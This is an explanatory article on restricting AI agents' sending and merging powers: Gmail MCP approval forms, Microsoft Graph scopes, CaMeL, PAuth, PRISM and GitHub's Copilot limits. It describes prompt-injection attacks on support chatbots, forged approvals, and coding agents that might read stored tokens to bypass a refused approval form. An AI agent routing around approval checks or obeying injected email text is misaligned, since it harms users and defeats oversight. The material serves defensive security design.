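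In September, Google's reference page listed only the first, so the fallback seems to have arrived with general availability or shortly before.

The fallback is a good example of a fail-safe default, because the server withholds the tool from old hosts instead of sending mail without asking. Some calls to the fallback may still require approval, depending on the organisation's policy and what the agent is trying to reach. Those calls presumably fail, since the host has no way to ask for it.

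The fallback could also suit a user who wants an agent only to draft, even if the host supports forms. Sending is one of Google's sensitive actions, so the fallback presumably doesn't offer it by default, though the user can check the tool list before relying on this. The fallback restricts only which tools are offered, so anyone who controls the host can get around it by switching to the other address or using the token elsewhere.

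### Labels on tools

Hosts that keep their own approval prompts need a way to determine which tools require approval. MCP lets a server label each tool, and three of these labels are relevant here.

| Label | What a "true" label means | What a host should assume if there is no label |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
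| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside people or systems | True |

The assumptions in the last column are cautious, so if a developer forgets to label a tool, the result is extra prompts rather than a silent deletion.

The MCP specification calls these labels hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's developer writes the labels, and nothing forces a tool to behave as its labels describe. A malicious server could offer a tool called get_weather, label it read-only, and use it to forward whatever the model passes in. A host that skips approval for read-only tools would run this one without approval.

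Google is unlikely to lie about its own tools, but even accurate labels can lead a host to ask for approval of the wrong actions. Under MCP's definition, an update that only adds something isn't destructive. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could correctly label send_message as non-destructive. A host that asks for approval only before destructive actions would then let the agent send email freely, but would ask the user before trashing a newsletter that they could easily restore.

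Labels also describe a tool in general, but the risk often depends on the particular call. A reminder to the user's own address and a price list to a competitor both go through send_message. So labels are useful for sorting tools on a settings page or choosing cautious defaults, but much less useful as the only check on whether a message goes out. Google's form avoids this problem because the server that carries out the action also determines whether the user must approve it.

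### The "AI-powered agent" setting

An app that wants access to people's Google accounts first registers with Google and gets a client for OAuth, the standard apps use to ask users for permission. The client is the identity the app presents when it asks. When an app signs users in with OAuth, the Gmail MCP server accepts its client only if the developer has selected "Use this client for an AI-powered agent". If an existing client can't use the setting, or the app also has features that don't involve an agent, Google tells the developer to create a separate client for the agent.

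The separate client by itself makes the agent's activity easier to review. A company's app might back up mail every night and also answer questions about it. If both features use one client, an administrator can't easily tell whether the backup or the agent opened a message. With two clients, the administrator can see which one did. Saltzer and Schroeder hoped that least privilege would shorten investigations in much the same way.

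The setting depends on developers being honest about whether their app is an agent. They have to declare that it is one to use the route that requires approval, but they can use the Gmail API without declaring anything.

Service accounts can't have the setting, but they still receive forms when they try a sensitive action. Even a service account with permission to act as every employee therefore needs approval for those actions.

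### What administrators can require

Organisations that use Google Workspace can control outside agents in several ways, such as choosing which apps may connect, deciding when users must review an agent's actions, and setting rules to prevent data leaks. These controls also apply to the Workspace CLI, Google's command-line tool for agents.

If a company's administrator forbids an agent to send mail, an employee can't override this, or the host's own restrictions, by accepting the form. A message goes out only if the scope, the administrator, the host and the user all allow it.

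This arrangement suits decisions that one employee shouldn't make alone. An employee with an urgent deadline has a good reason to click "yes", but an administrator can decide beforehand, without that pressure, that no agent may email from the payroll account. The employee still has to read a reply to Ariel, though, because an administrator can't judge whether it's accurate.

Google has a similar control for agents that people build with its own tools. In August, Google (2026) pointed administrators to a setting that requires user approval for sensitive steps in the automated workflows employees create in Workspace Studio.

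### Agents that run while nobody is there

According to Google's guide, service accounts that run unattended "can run only actions that don't require interactive approval". If the server returns a form during such a run, nobody can accept it, so the message isn't sent.

This is a sensible default for an agent that reads strangers' mail, but it's awkward for the meeting reminders in the earlier example, which have to go out on time.

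The reminders don't need a language model, because a short program can look up tomorrow's meetings and email fixed text to each attendee. According to Smith, Google doesn't apply its new rules for agents to deterministic scripts (programs that follow fixed steps) as long as they have their own OAuth client. The user could give such a script its own token, limited to gmail.send for mail and read-only access to the calendar, and keep that token away from the agent.

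A company that wants a model to write and send individual replies overnight could ask an administrator whether a policy can waive approval for the agent, or keep a night shift to review drafts. Sending through the Gmail API would technically work, but Google is about to forbid it.

### Sending through the Gmail API instead

An app with an ordinary Gmail API token can almost certainly send email without going through Google's approval form, because the form is part of the MCP server, not the API. Glama's *send_gmail_message*, a page in a directory of MCP tools, describes a tool from a community-built server that sends email this way. The tool takes a recipient, a subject and some text, sends the email through the Gmail API, and returns the sent message's ID. Any request for the user's approval has to come from the host.

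An app that normally uses Google's MCP server could switch to the API too. In Google's sample request for the create_draft tool, the caller attaches the user's token, so the app must hold that token. The scopes in Google's setup guide are broad enough to allow sending.

It is still unclear whether the API accepts a token from a client that has declared itself an agent. Smith's reading of Google's rules suggests that it does, because from February 2027 Google will limit how much such agents can use the API but won't technically block them. That limit is Google's standard usage tier, and Google expects fewer than 1% of active developers to need more. The limit wouldn't stop someone with a stolen token from sending a few hundred emails.

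A developer can settle this on a test account in two steps:

1. Ask the MCP server to send a message to the test account itself, and refuse the form. Nothing should arrive.
2. Use the same token to send the same message through the Gmail API.

If the second message arrives, Google's approval covers only mail that goes through its MCP server.

A misled model can't normally take this route, because it isn't given the token and can use only the tools on its list. Coding agents are an exception, because an agent that can run commands on the user's computer might find the file where its host stores the token, then write code that calls the API. It might do this even without an attacker's encouragement. Some of the agents that Yang and colleagues tested switched to more powerful tools after ordinary ones returned errors, and an agent could treat a refused form as another error to work around. The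 host should keep its token where the agent's commands can't read it.

Google is using its terms of service to discourage the API route. From 1 February 2027, according to Smith, any tool an AI agent operates must reach Gmail and the rest of Workspace through Google's MCP servers. Developers may not disguise an agent to avoid the rule, and Google can cut off an app or suspend an account that breaks it. This should work fairly well on established companies, which have a lot to lose, but it won't deter a thief with a stolen token.

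The new terms also let apps process Workspace data only for active tasks that the user has authorised, and require apps to delete the data when the user disconnects. If testers' complaints about the assistant Instinct were accurate, rules like these would have forbidden what it did, though Google would still have had to detect the violation.

The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports complaints from business customers and developers that the new controls could make agents harder to build. These complaints are partly fair. Smith points out that if the sending tools remain limited to partners, a small developer can't send through the MCP server or, after February, through the API without breaking the terms. Google would then be choosing which companies' agents may send email, which has little to do with whether a user approved a message.

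The rule is easiest to defend for sending, where the MCP server adds a check. Google could strengthen that check by making the Gmail API refuse send requests from any client with the agent setting. Developers who declared their agents honestly then could not bypass the form, even by accident, and a token stolen from one of their apps would be less useful to a thief. The API would still accept send requests from undeclared agents.

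### Google's advice on malicious email

Besides relying on the form, Google tells developers in its guide that they must screen the model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection, using either Google's Model Armor service or their own system.

The guide also advises users not to ask an AI application to process email from unverified sources. This advice, like the trusted-senders option in Meta's Rule of Two, is hard to follow with an ordinary mailbox.

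### How Microsoft's arrangement differs

Microsoft's controls let administrators review and limit an agent before it starts work. Wombatech's *Understand agent details in Microsoft 365 admin center*, a copy of a Microsoft help page, describes tabs where an administrator can choose which employees may use an agent, see its tools and information sources, and grant it permission to access data and perform actions. Not every tab applies to every agent. An administrator who sees a mail-sending tool on an agent that should only summarise can deal with it before anyone connects a mailbox.

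Microsoft internally uses trusted MCP servers, keeps a catalogue of them, and requires consent before an agent makes changes. Swetha Kumar, a security engineer at Microsoft, warns that a single badly configured server "can give the AI the keys to your data".

When an outside agent reaches Outlook through Microsoft Graph, the token's permissions mostly determine what it can do. The table compares this route with Google's MCP server.

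| What the user wants | Gmail through Google's MCP server | Outlook through Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that only drafts | Block the sending tools; with the scopes in Google's guide, the token can still send | Grant Mail.ReadWrite without Mail.Send, and the token can't send |
| An agent that sends after approval | Google's server asks, through the host | The host has to ask |
| An agent that sends unattended | The server withholds messages that need approval | The agent can send if it has Mail.Send |

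Microsoft's arrangement is better for an agent that should only draft. But once an agent has Mail.Send, its messages will go out unreviewed if the host doesn't ask the user for approval. Google's server would prevent this. On Microsoft 365, a developer could get a similar result by giving the agent's host only Mail.ReadWrite and leaving the user to send each draft from Outlook.

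## Allowing some messages and blocking others

A choice between "can send" and "can't send" is too coarse for agents that have to send email without asking anyone. Many customer-service chatbots, for example, offer to email customers a transcript of their chat, which sounds like a harmless use of send permission.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) explains that allowing some messages and blocking others can be quite dangerous. The article is based on De Ceukelaire's talk at the security conference DEF CON 34. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which arranges payments to researchers who report security flaws. The research earned more than $50,000 in such payments in a few weekends.

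A chat transcript contains whatever the customer typed. If the chatbot emails the transcript to any address the customer supplies, a stranger can type a false notice and have the company deliver it to somebody else. One chatbot also held conversations by email and didn't properly check who was writing. Researchers forged a message that seemed to come from the victim, and the chatbot sent the victim a phishing email from the company's real support address.

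The danger of a narrow sending tool depends on which parts of the message a stranger controls:

| What the stranger chooses | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Recipient and text | Send anything to anyone in the company's name |
| Text only, because the transcript goes to the customer's own verified address | Send themselves a strange email |
| Recipient only, because the text is fixed | Annoy people with unwanted messages |

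The tool therefore needs a limit on at least one of the two, and the limit has to cover every way of adding a recipient. Some chatbots copied their reply to everyone copied on the incoming message, so an attacker who forged a customer's message and added their own address could receive the customer's account data. In another attack, the mail system verified one sender address, but the chatbot looked up the account for a different one. The program should use the verified address for every later step.

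For transcripts, the company could simply offer a download in the chat window, which requires no send permission at all.

### What fixed limits bound

A fixed limit applies to every message the agent sends, whatever its task. Five kinds are useful for email:

| Limit | What it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients | Who can receive a message | Those people can receive anything |
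| Hourly cap | How many people the agent reaches before someone notices | One message can leak a whole file |
| Delay before delivery | How long the user has to cancel | Nobody looks in time |
| Separate mailbox for the agent | What the agent can read, and whose name it uses | Sensitive mail may still arrive there |
| Separate sending program | Which software holds send permission | A harmful message may meet the program's rules |

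**Approved recipients.** A list of exact addresses is stricter than a rule that allows everyone at company.com, because a company's addresses can include mailing lists and accounts that forward mail elsewhere. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the list. If the rule is "anyone in the user's contacts" and the agent can add contacts, a malicious email could get the agent to add the attacker as a contact and then email them.

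A list of approved recipients works well for a weekly report to four managers, but not for a support agent that answers new customers every day. The support agent could instead reply only to the verified address that wrote to it. An attacker could still ask the agent for information, but couldn't make it email anyone else.

**Caps and delays.** A cap should count recipients, since one message can go to 50 people, as Melissa's did. Suppose the cap is *r* recipients an hour, each message waits *d* hours before delivery, and the user notices a problem *t* hours after it starts. If the user can then cancel everything still waiting, the most people a misled agent can reach is:

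*r* × max(0, *t* − *d*)

If an agent can email at most 20 people an hour and the user notices a problem after eight hours, the agent can reach 160 people with no sending delay, 140 with a one-hour delay and nobody with an eight-hour delay. A short delay therefore gives little protection overnight.

An eight-hour delay before sending is almost the same as leaving drafts for the user to send, except that a delayed message goes out if the user doesn't look at it. Delays are best for routine mail, where a missed deadline would be worse than a clumsy sentence.

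An agent with its own mailbox and address can read only the mail that people send or forward to it. It can't read the user's old correspondence or password resets, and recipients can see that its messages didn't come from the user's own account.

The protection fails if the new mailbox receives secrets. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire point out that support inboxes often receive login codes for the company's accounts with other services. They describe how an agent that monitors such an inbox could pass a code to an attacker, who could then log in to the company's social media account. Nobody should use an agent's address to register for other services.

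**A separate sending program.** The agent passes each proposed message to a second program, which alone holds the token for sending. That program checks the message against its rules and either sends it or blocks it. On Microsoft 365, the agent's token could have the Mail.ReadWrite permission and the second program's token Mail.Send. The second program should be ordinary code rather than another language model, which a malicious email might also mislead.

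The separation also needs to hold if an attacker takes control of the agent's process. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes one way to ensure this with seL4, a small operating system core. The agent runs in an isolated compartment, and the system gives it channels only to the functions its task needs. These channels are capabilities of the kind Hardy recommended for Tymshare's compiler. A channel to a sending function would still carry any recipient and text the agent supplied, so the program at the other end has to check them.

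*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a service that makes this sort of check. For each task, people list the permitted actions and resources, and the agent can't add to the list. The service checks every request against the list before carrying it out. One version also ties the agent's token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. That version passed all eight of its planned tests, including attempts to use a stolen token and replay a request. The tests checked the implementation, but don't show how well the design would withstand a determined attacker.

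### A rule for one task

Fixed limits have to be loose enough for everything the agent does. A rule written for a single task can be much tighter.

Suppose the user tells an agent, "Send the minutes to everyone who attended." When the request arrives, the sending program copies the addresses on the meeting's calendar entry into a set *A* and identifies the minutes file *F*. It then permits a message only if:

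- it has not already sent one for this task
- every address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields is in *A*
- the only attachment is *F*
- the text is a standard covering note

The table shows how the program would treat some messages the agent might propose.

| Proposed message | Decision |
|---|---|
| The minutes, to everyone on the calendar entry | Send |
| The same, plus a "new address for Priya" that the agent found in an email | Refuse |
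| A salary spreadsheet, to everyone on the calendar entry | Refuse |
| The minutes again, an hour later | Refuse |

The email about Priya may be genuine, but anyone could have written it, so the program refuses the address. It accepts the people on the calendar entry because the user chose them, which is true only if the user created the entry. The program copies the list at the start, so anyone added to the entry later won't receive the minutes.

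An ordinary send permission can't express any of this. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer money", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Existing scopes mostly authorise operators. Adding narrower scopes, such as one for transfers up to $500, doesn't solve the problem, because the permitted values depend on the task and often on information that becomes available only while the agent is working, such as the meeting's attendee list.

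### How CaMeL works

Each task needs its own rule, and few users would write these by hand. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, solves part of this problem. It uses general rules, such as "the recipient must come from a trusted source", and tracks where each value in a task came from.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the method and extend it. Applied to the minutes, it would go roughly like this:

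1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request but none of the user's mail. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the meeting, get the attendees, find the minutes, send them.
2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools. It returns only the value the plan requested.
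4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Anything calculated from that value keeps the labels.
5. Before each tool call, a short function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

The separation between the two models comes from a design Willison proposed in 2023. It prevents a malicious email from changing the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the email. An attacker can still affect the values the quarantined model returns, for example by making it return the wrong address for Bob. But the interpreter labels that address as coming from an email, so the check in step 5 can refuse to send anything there.

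Labels need to be detailed because, for example, the user may have written the description of one calendar entry and a stranger the description of another. CaMeL can treat the first description as trusted and the second as untrusted, but it has to check the actual entry to distinguish them.

### What CaMeL's checks cost

The method can also block messages the user wants. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan is to read messages in a chat channel, extract Bob's address and send him "Meeting at 3pm". The check fails because the address came from other people's messages. If the user had asked the agent to look up Bob's address in that channel, blocking the message would be a false refusal.

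The researchers ran 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks for agents, to see how often this happens. AgentDojo can plant malicious instructions in the data the agent reads, but the researchers left them out, so every block was a false refusal. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5.

CaMeL completed 49 of the tasks. Another 22 failed under both CaMeL and the extended system because the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and a stronger model would probably get many of these right. Both systems blocked another 17. Only the extended system completed the remaining nine, mostly because CaMeL made further checks while the plan ran. CaMeL's rules therefore stopped between 17 and 26 harmless tasks, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of them all.

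The extended system, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. If it finds a path that would break a rule, it describes the problem to the privileged model, which tries to write a better plan. This avoids starting tasks that can't finish. Checking the whole plan also allows rules about the order of events, such as "don't isolate a computer until someone has approved it". CaMeL's own rules apply to one call at a time, so they aren't well suited to the one-message limit in the minutes example.

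Checking early could make CaMeLoT reject a good plan for the minutes, though. The attendee list isn't available until the agent opens the calendar, and CaMeLoT treats any value it can't yet verify as untrusted. Nikolaou and colleagues leave checks that depend on such details to CaMeL, which makes them while the plan runs.

### Three systems that set permissions for each task

Several systems published in 2026 try to work out an agent's permissions from its task. They differ mainly in whether they limit only the tools the agent can use or also the values it can pass to them.

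**PAuth**, by Sharma and colleagues, limits both. The user signs the text of the task, and each service involved receives a copy. A language model at each service translates the text into simple code. Ordinary software then derives a rule for each call the service should expect.

The paper's main example is the instruction to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, so the agent can't alter it. Chase checks the signature, divides by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

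The same method would let a mail service check that the recipients of the minutes match a signed list from the calendar. But if the task is to email "the third address in my contacts file", the mail service can't predict the address and has to ask the user. The agent can avoid this question by looking up the address first and having the user confirm a new version of the task that includes it.

PAuth requires either mail providers to change their services or a company to run a trusted program between the agent and the mail service. That program would hold the ordinary tokens and send only what the rules allow, much like the separate sending program described earlier. The services also see the user's request, which they normally wouldn't.

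**Risk-aware causal gating** hides dangerous tools until the agent needs them and has met a condition for using them. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) rate creating a draft as medium risk and sending an email as high risk. The send_email tool stays off the model's tool list until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user only asked for a summary, the tool never appears.

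The system also prefers safer ways of doing a task. It gives each possible sequence of tools a score:

score = number of tools + *λ* × total risk

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and *λ* (lambda) sets how heavily risk is weighted. The system picks the sequence with the lowest score. At the default *λ* = 2, creating a draft adds 3 to the score and sending an email adds 9, so the system will take several extra low-risk steps to avoid sending.

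**PRISM** uses experiments to find out which tools a type of task needs. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, define a tool's necessity as:

chance of success with the tool − chance of success without it

Researchers estimate how much an agent needs each tool by removing tools in a simulated environment and running the task again. In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in a log and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading files, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Removing the tool for sending email made no measurable difference, so an agent doing this job shouldn't have it.

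This is a practical way to estimate *N*, the set of permissions a task needs, and it is better than counting how often agents use a tool. In the same example, agents ran terminal commands in 31% of attempts but did just as well without them.

PRISM groups similar tasks into roles, such as "file bug reports", and gives each role a fixed set of tools. Before the agent starts a task, a classifier reads the task's description and picks a role. If the classifier is unsure, the agent gets only the tools that the two likeliest roles share, and the user has to approve any others.

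### Results and costs

The three teams used different tests, so the rows below can't be compared directly.

| System | Tests | Ordinary tasks | Attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth, from Sharma and colleagues | AuthBench: 100 tasks and 634 calls outside the task | 71 ran without a question; all 100 did after rewording | All 634 calls stopped until the user decided | $0.002 to $0.038 per task |
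| Causal gating, from Iyer and Babu | RiskGate: 182 tasks, 80 of them also used for 240 attacks on each of seven models | All completed by a scripted agent | No attack made a model call the targeted tool, against 25% with a filter that ignored risk | About 17% more tokens than that filter |
| PRISM, from Luo and colleagues | 325 tasks from three benchmarks, plus 486 attacks from AgentDojo | 78.2% completed, against 79.4% with every tool | Agent took a high-risk action in 6.1% of cases, against 58.2% with every tool | 512 trial runs per benchmark, and user confirmation in 6.8% of sessions |

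PAuth's result on attacks is impressive because it includes calls to the right tool with the wrong amount or recipient, all of which an ordinary send permission would let through. But PAuth could run all 100 tasks without asking only after Sharma and colleagues reworded 29 of them to remove vague instructions. The first figure, 71, probably better reflects how people write requests. At that rate, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would be asked about roughly three of them.

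The zero for causal gating follows almost directly from the design. A model can't call a tool that isn't available, so even the scripted agent, which obeyed every malicious instruction it could, never succeeded. The result shows that the gate opened at the right time in these tests, but sending could still be unsafe afterwards. Once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient, an attacker might get the agent to put a different address in the message, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this.

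The gate also depends on the confirmation being genuine. When the researchers let an attack forge one, the defence failed. In a realistic example from Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, an email quoted an invented earlier reply from a company's support team. The support system displayed the quotation as a real message, and the agent could take it as approval for a $4,200 refund. A confirmation should therefore come from a button or a record that outsiders can't write to, never from the text of an email.

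PRISM's remaining failures were mostly in tasks that needed permission to change something. Sending the minutes also needs such permission, so PRISM would give the agent a sending tool, and nothing in its method would limit which addresses the agent could send to. PRISM is most useful for taking send permission away from agents that don't need it. The team used fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fewer of the attacks would probably work on newer ones.

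Task completion rates for agents using CaMeL vary a lot between these papers. Luo and colleagues found that an agent using CaMeL completed 77.1% of tasks, only slightly fewer than the unrestricted agent, while in Nikolaou and colleagues' test, an agent using it completed about half. The models, tasks and rules were all different. A developer considering any of these systems should test it on the mail their own agent handles.

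A language model can also judge each risky call. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) restricts the tools available at each step, then requires a judge model to approve any call that would change something. The paper reports fewer successful attacks on AgentDojo than with the benchmark's own defences, and more completed tasks than with no defence. The judge can handle vague requests better than a fixed rule, but it relies on a summary of the agent's progress that includes tool outputs, so malicious text might reach it.

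### When the rule doesn't match the request

A rule derived from a request can be wrong even if the software enforces it perfectly. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's excess authority in terms of the smallest set of actions its task requires, but concedes that this set is usually unknown in advance.

The minutes seem like an easy case, but a calendar entry records who was invited, not who came. Suppose it lists eight people. Six attended, two didn't, and a contractor joined through a link that a colleague had forwarded. If *P* is the set of people the rule permits and *W* is the set the user wants to reach, the rule makes two kinds of mistake:

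- *P* \ *W*, the people it wrongly permits, contains the two who stayed away.
- *W* \ *P*, the people it wrongly excludes, contains the contractor.

Sending the minutes to two absent colleagues is probably fine, and may even be what the user meant, but it would be a serious mistake if the meeting was about one of them.

One of PAuth's published rules covers a user's request to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The rule looks through recent transactions for the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and permits a refund to whoever sent it. It doesn't check whether the sender is a friend. If a stranger had also sent 10.00, the agent could follow the rule exactly and still refund the wrong person.

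Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem because ordinary permissions are too broad even when the request is clear. That criticism is fair, but users will face both problems at once, and a precise rule based on a misunderstanding can look more trustworthy than it is.

The PAuth paper suggests having the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. If the task is to email meeting minutes to eight people, the software could show the file name and the addresses, and let the user remove two and add a contractor. The user makes one decision, before the agent starts, by checking a list of people they know. In PAuth's benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls, so approving each call would take much more effort and require the user to check intermediate figures they had never mentioned.

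### What happens after a false refusal

False refusals can make an agent less safe in the long run. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues expect that users who are repeatedly asked for more access will approve broad increases so they can get on with their work. Someone who has approved three extra recipients in a morning may well choose "allow all" for the fourth.

The burden varies between systems. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, which keeps each tool in a separate environment, and found that it reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly flagged up to 20% of cases when tasks needed several tools. Their own system, SEAgent, matched the success rate of an unprotected agent. It labels tools by sensitivity and tracks how information moves between them, so it doesn't have to predict the exact steps of each task.

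The settings matter as much as the design. When Iyer and Babu reduced *λ* from 2 to 0.5, their system kept choosing short routes through tools it wasn't yet allowed to use, and it failed half of the tasks that eventually required a risky action.

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent borrow extra authority for a limited time. The agent starts with very little and pays for anything more from a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions cost more, and the price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If *φ* (phi) is the share of the combination the agent has already used in the session, the price is multiplied by:

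1 / (1 − *φ*)

This gives 1.5 for one of the three properties and 3 for two. The system never allows all three together. An agent that has read strangers' mail and private files would therefore have to start a new session, with a cleared context, before it could send the minutes.

The proposal is promising because a temporary increase in permissions expires automatically, whereas users tend to forget about permissions they granted in a hurry. But it is untested. A planner designed only to finish its task might use up its whole budget early, and how much of the budget each permission uses depends on someone's judgement of how dangerous it is.

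A simpler improvement is to ask the user a narrower question after blocking a message. A user who agrees to "Send this copy of the minutes to the contractor as well?" makes an exception for one message, whereas agreeing to "Allow this agent to send email?" removes the rule altogether. The agent also shouldn't have another way to send the message, since some agents switch to more powerful tools after an error.

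### Harmful messages to permitted recipients

Even a perfect list of approved recipients doesn't make a message's contents safe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent can send email at all, a malicious instruction can get it to put sensitive data in a plausible message. The attacker may be on the list, as a customer or supplier who normally gets replies.

CaMeL's labels help protect secrets because they record who may read each piece of information. Suppose the agent writes the minutes itself and includes a line from the user's private notes. The label on that line allows only the user to read it, so a check can stop the message even though every recipient is on the calendar entry. A plain list of approved recipients would let the message through.

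Labels help much less with false information, which may not be confidential. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire posted a comment about a non-existent discount code on a company's forum. The company's software had indexed the forum along with its official help pages, so when a customer asked about discounts, the agent could cite the comment as fact. The customer would get a wrong answer to a question they had asked, sent from the right address. To prevent this, the company would have to keep public comments out of the material its agent treats as official.

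Harm can also build up over many messages that are each acceptable. A supplier who asks one question a day might eventually learn the company's whole price list. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting this accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. An hourly cap on messages slows it but doesn't stop it, because the cap doesn't track what the recipient has learned.

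For routine mail such as meeting reminders, the company can avoid most of these problems by setting both the text and the recipients in advance. But a reply to a customer's complaint needs new text, and rules about addresses or attachments can't check whether it is true. If a mistake would be expensive, the agent should save a draft for someone who knows the customer to review.

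## The same division in code changes and payments

Programmers and accounts departments separated preparation from release long before AI agents had access to email. A programmer can propose a change to a project without being able to add it, and a clerk can prepare a bank transfer without being able to release it. Agents now write code and make purchases, which raises the same question of which steps they should be able to finish alone.

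### Pull requests and branch protection

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which also stores the history of changes. They work on branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The main branch usually holds the version that users will get. A change typically reaches them like this:

1. A programmer edits the code on a new branch.
2. The programmer opens a pull request, a page that shows which lines would change and asks for a review.
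3. Colleagues comment, and automated tests run.
4. Somebody merges the pull request, which adds the change to the main branch.
5. The team deploys the new version, meaning it installs the code where people use it.

Opening a pull request is roughly like saving a draft, and merging is like sending. Many teams deploy automatically after each merge. On those teams, an agent that can merge can change the live product, even if it has no deployment tool.

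Branch protection can stop anyone with write access from changing the main branch directly, which a pull request alone doesn't do. *About protected branches*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, explains that administrators can require a set number of approvals and successful tests before anyone merges. GitHub enforces these rules on its own servers, so they hold even if a malicious message has misled the agent.

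Some of the details matter a lot for agents:

- By default, the rules don't apply to administrators. An agent that works with an administrator's token could probably merge without a review.
- An approval can outlast the code it was for. Administrators can have GitHub cancel approvals when the proposed change is altered, but this is optional. Email agents that can edit a draft after the user has checked it create the same problem, and cancelling the approval would be a good remedy there too.
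- Anyone with write access can report that a required test has passed, unless an administrator specifies which app must report it. A skipped test also counts as a pass.

### Limits on GitHub's coding agent

Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's coding agent. A user gives it a task, and it works on GitHub's servers and proposes a change. As of April 2026, GitHub stated that the agent could write to only one branch and couldn't mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that the agent can't reach other repositories.

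According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an approval from the person who gave the agent the task doesn't count towards the required number either, so somebody else has to review the change. Otherwise a programmer could avoid a two-person rule by having the agent write the code and then approving it. With email, the user who asked for a reply is usually the only person who checks it. This is fine for most correspondence, but a company might want a second person to read a message that commits it to a contract.

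During 2026, GitHub introduced or documented several ways to relax these limits:

| Step | Default | How people can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Run automated jobs on the agent's code | A person with write access must agree | An administrator can let the jobs run immediately |
| Approve a pull request | Only people's approvals count | An administrator can let Copilot's code reviewer approve too |
| Merge | A person merges | A user can turn on Agent Merge or auto-merge |

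According to GitHub, Agent Merge in the Copilot app uses a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and then merge it as soon as the rules allow. A version on GitHub's website fixes failed jobs and merge conflicts, and users can combine it with auto-merge.

With these features, the user can agree to a merge before the final code exists. If the branch's rules require a colleague's approval and cancel that approval after every new change, somebody still sees the final version. If the repository requires no reviews, turning on Agent Merge is very close to giving the agent send permission.

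### Code that runs before anyone approves it

A test has to run the proposed code, so a pull request can do damage before anyone merges it. GitHub runs tests through workflows, which are automated jobs that may have access to passwords and other secrets. Suppose an agent follows instructions in a malicious bug report and adds a line that sends those secrets to an outside site. The secrets leak when the tests run, even if a reviewer later rejects the change.

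By default, GitHub Actions workflows don't run on code from Copilot's coding agent until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares this to how an outside contributor to an open-source project is treated. Waiting for approval delays test results, so in March GitHub began letting administrators skip the approval. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then get write access to the repository or read its secrets.

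Under the default, the reviewer has to decide whether the code is safe to run before seeing the test results. A team could avoid much of this problem by running the first tests on a machine with no secrets and no internet access. Those tests wouldn't need approval, and the team could save the more privileged jobs for code that somebody has read.

When an agent opens a pull request in a public repository, it also publishes the contents, because anyone can read them immediately. If the agent pastes a customer's details into the description, closing the pull request won't make them private again.

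### When another AI approves the change

On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting its AI code reviewer give approvals that count towards the required number. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is off by default and administrators can limit it to certain files.

In *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, an article for German software teams, Cornelißen (2026) objects that a rule requiring one approval checks only the number of approvals, not whether a second person reviewed the change. If a company has promised its customers or auditors that a second developer reviews every change, letting Copilot approve pull requests can break that promise while still satisfying the repository's rule.

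GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot's reviewer can also review pull requests that Copilot cloud agent wrote. It's unclear from the two announcements whether the reviewer's approval counts on those pull requests. If it does, and auto-merge is on, code could reach the main branch without a person reading it. A team can check whether it counts by giving the agent a harmless task in a test repository that requires one approval.

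The reviewer has two weaknesses that an attacker could use. Cornelißen points out that it skips the files that list a project's dependencies, the outside packages the project relies on. Attackers sometimes publish a malicious package with a name close to a popular one, and a careful person would notice it in these files. The reviewer also takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, according to GitHub. This lets programmers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a misled agent change the instructions its reviewer will follow. Administrators who turn on AI approvals should exclude both kinds of file from AI approval.

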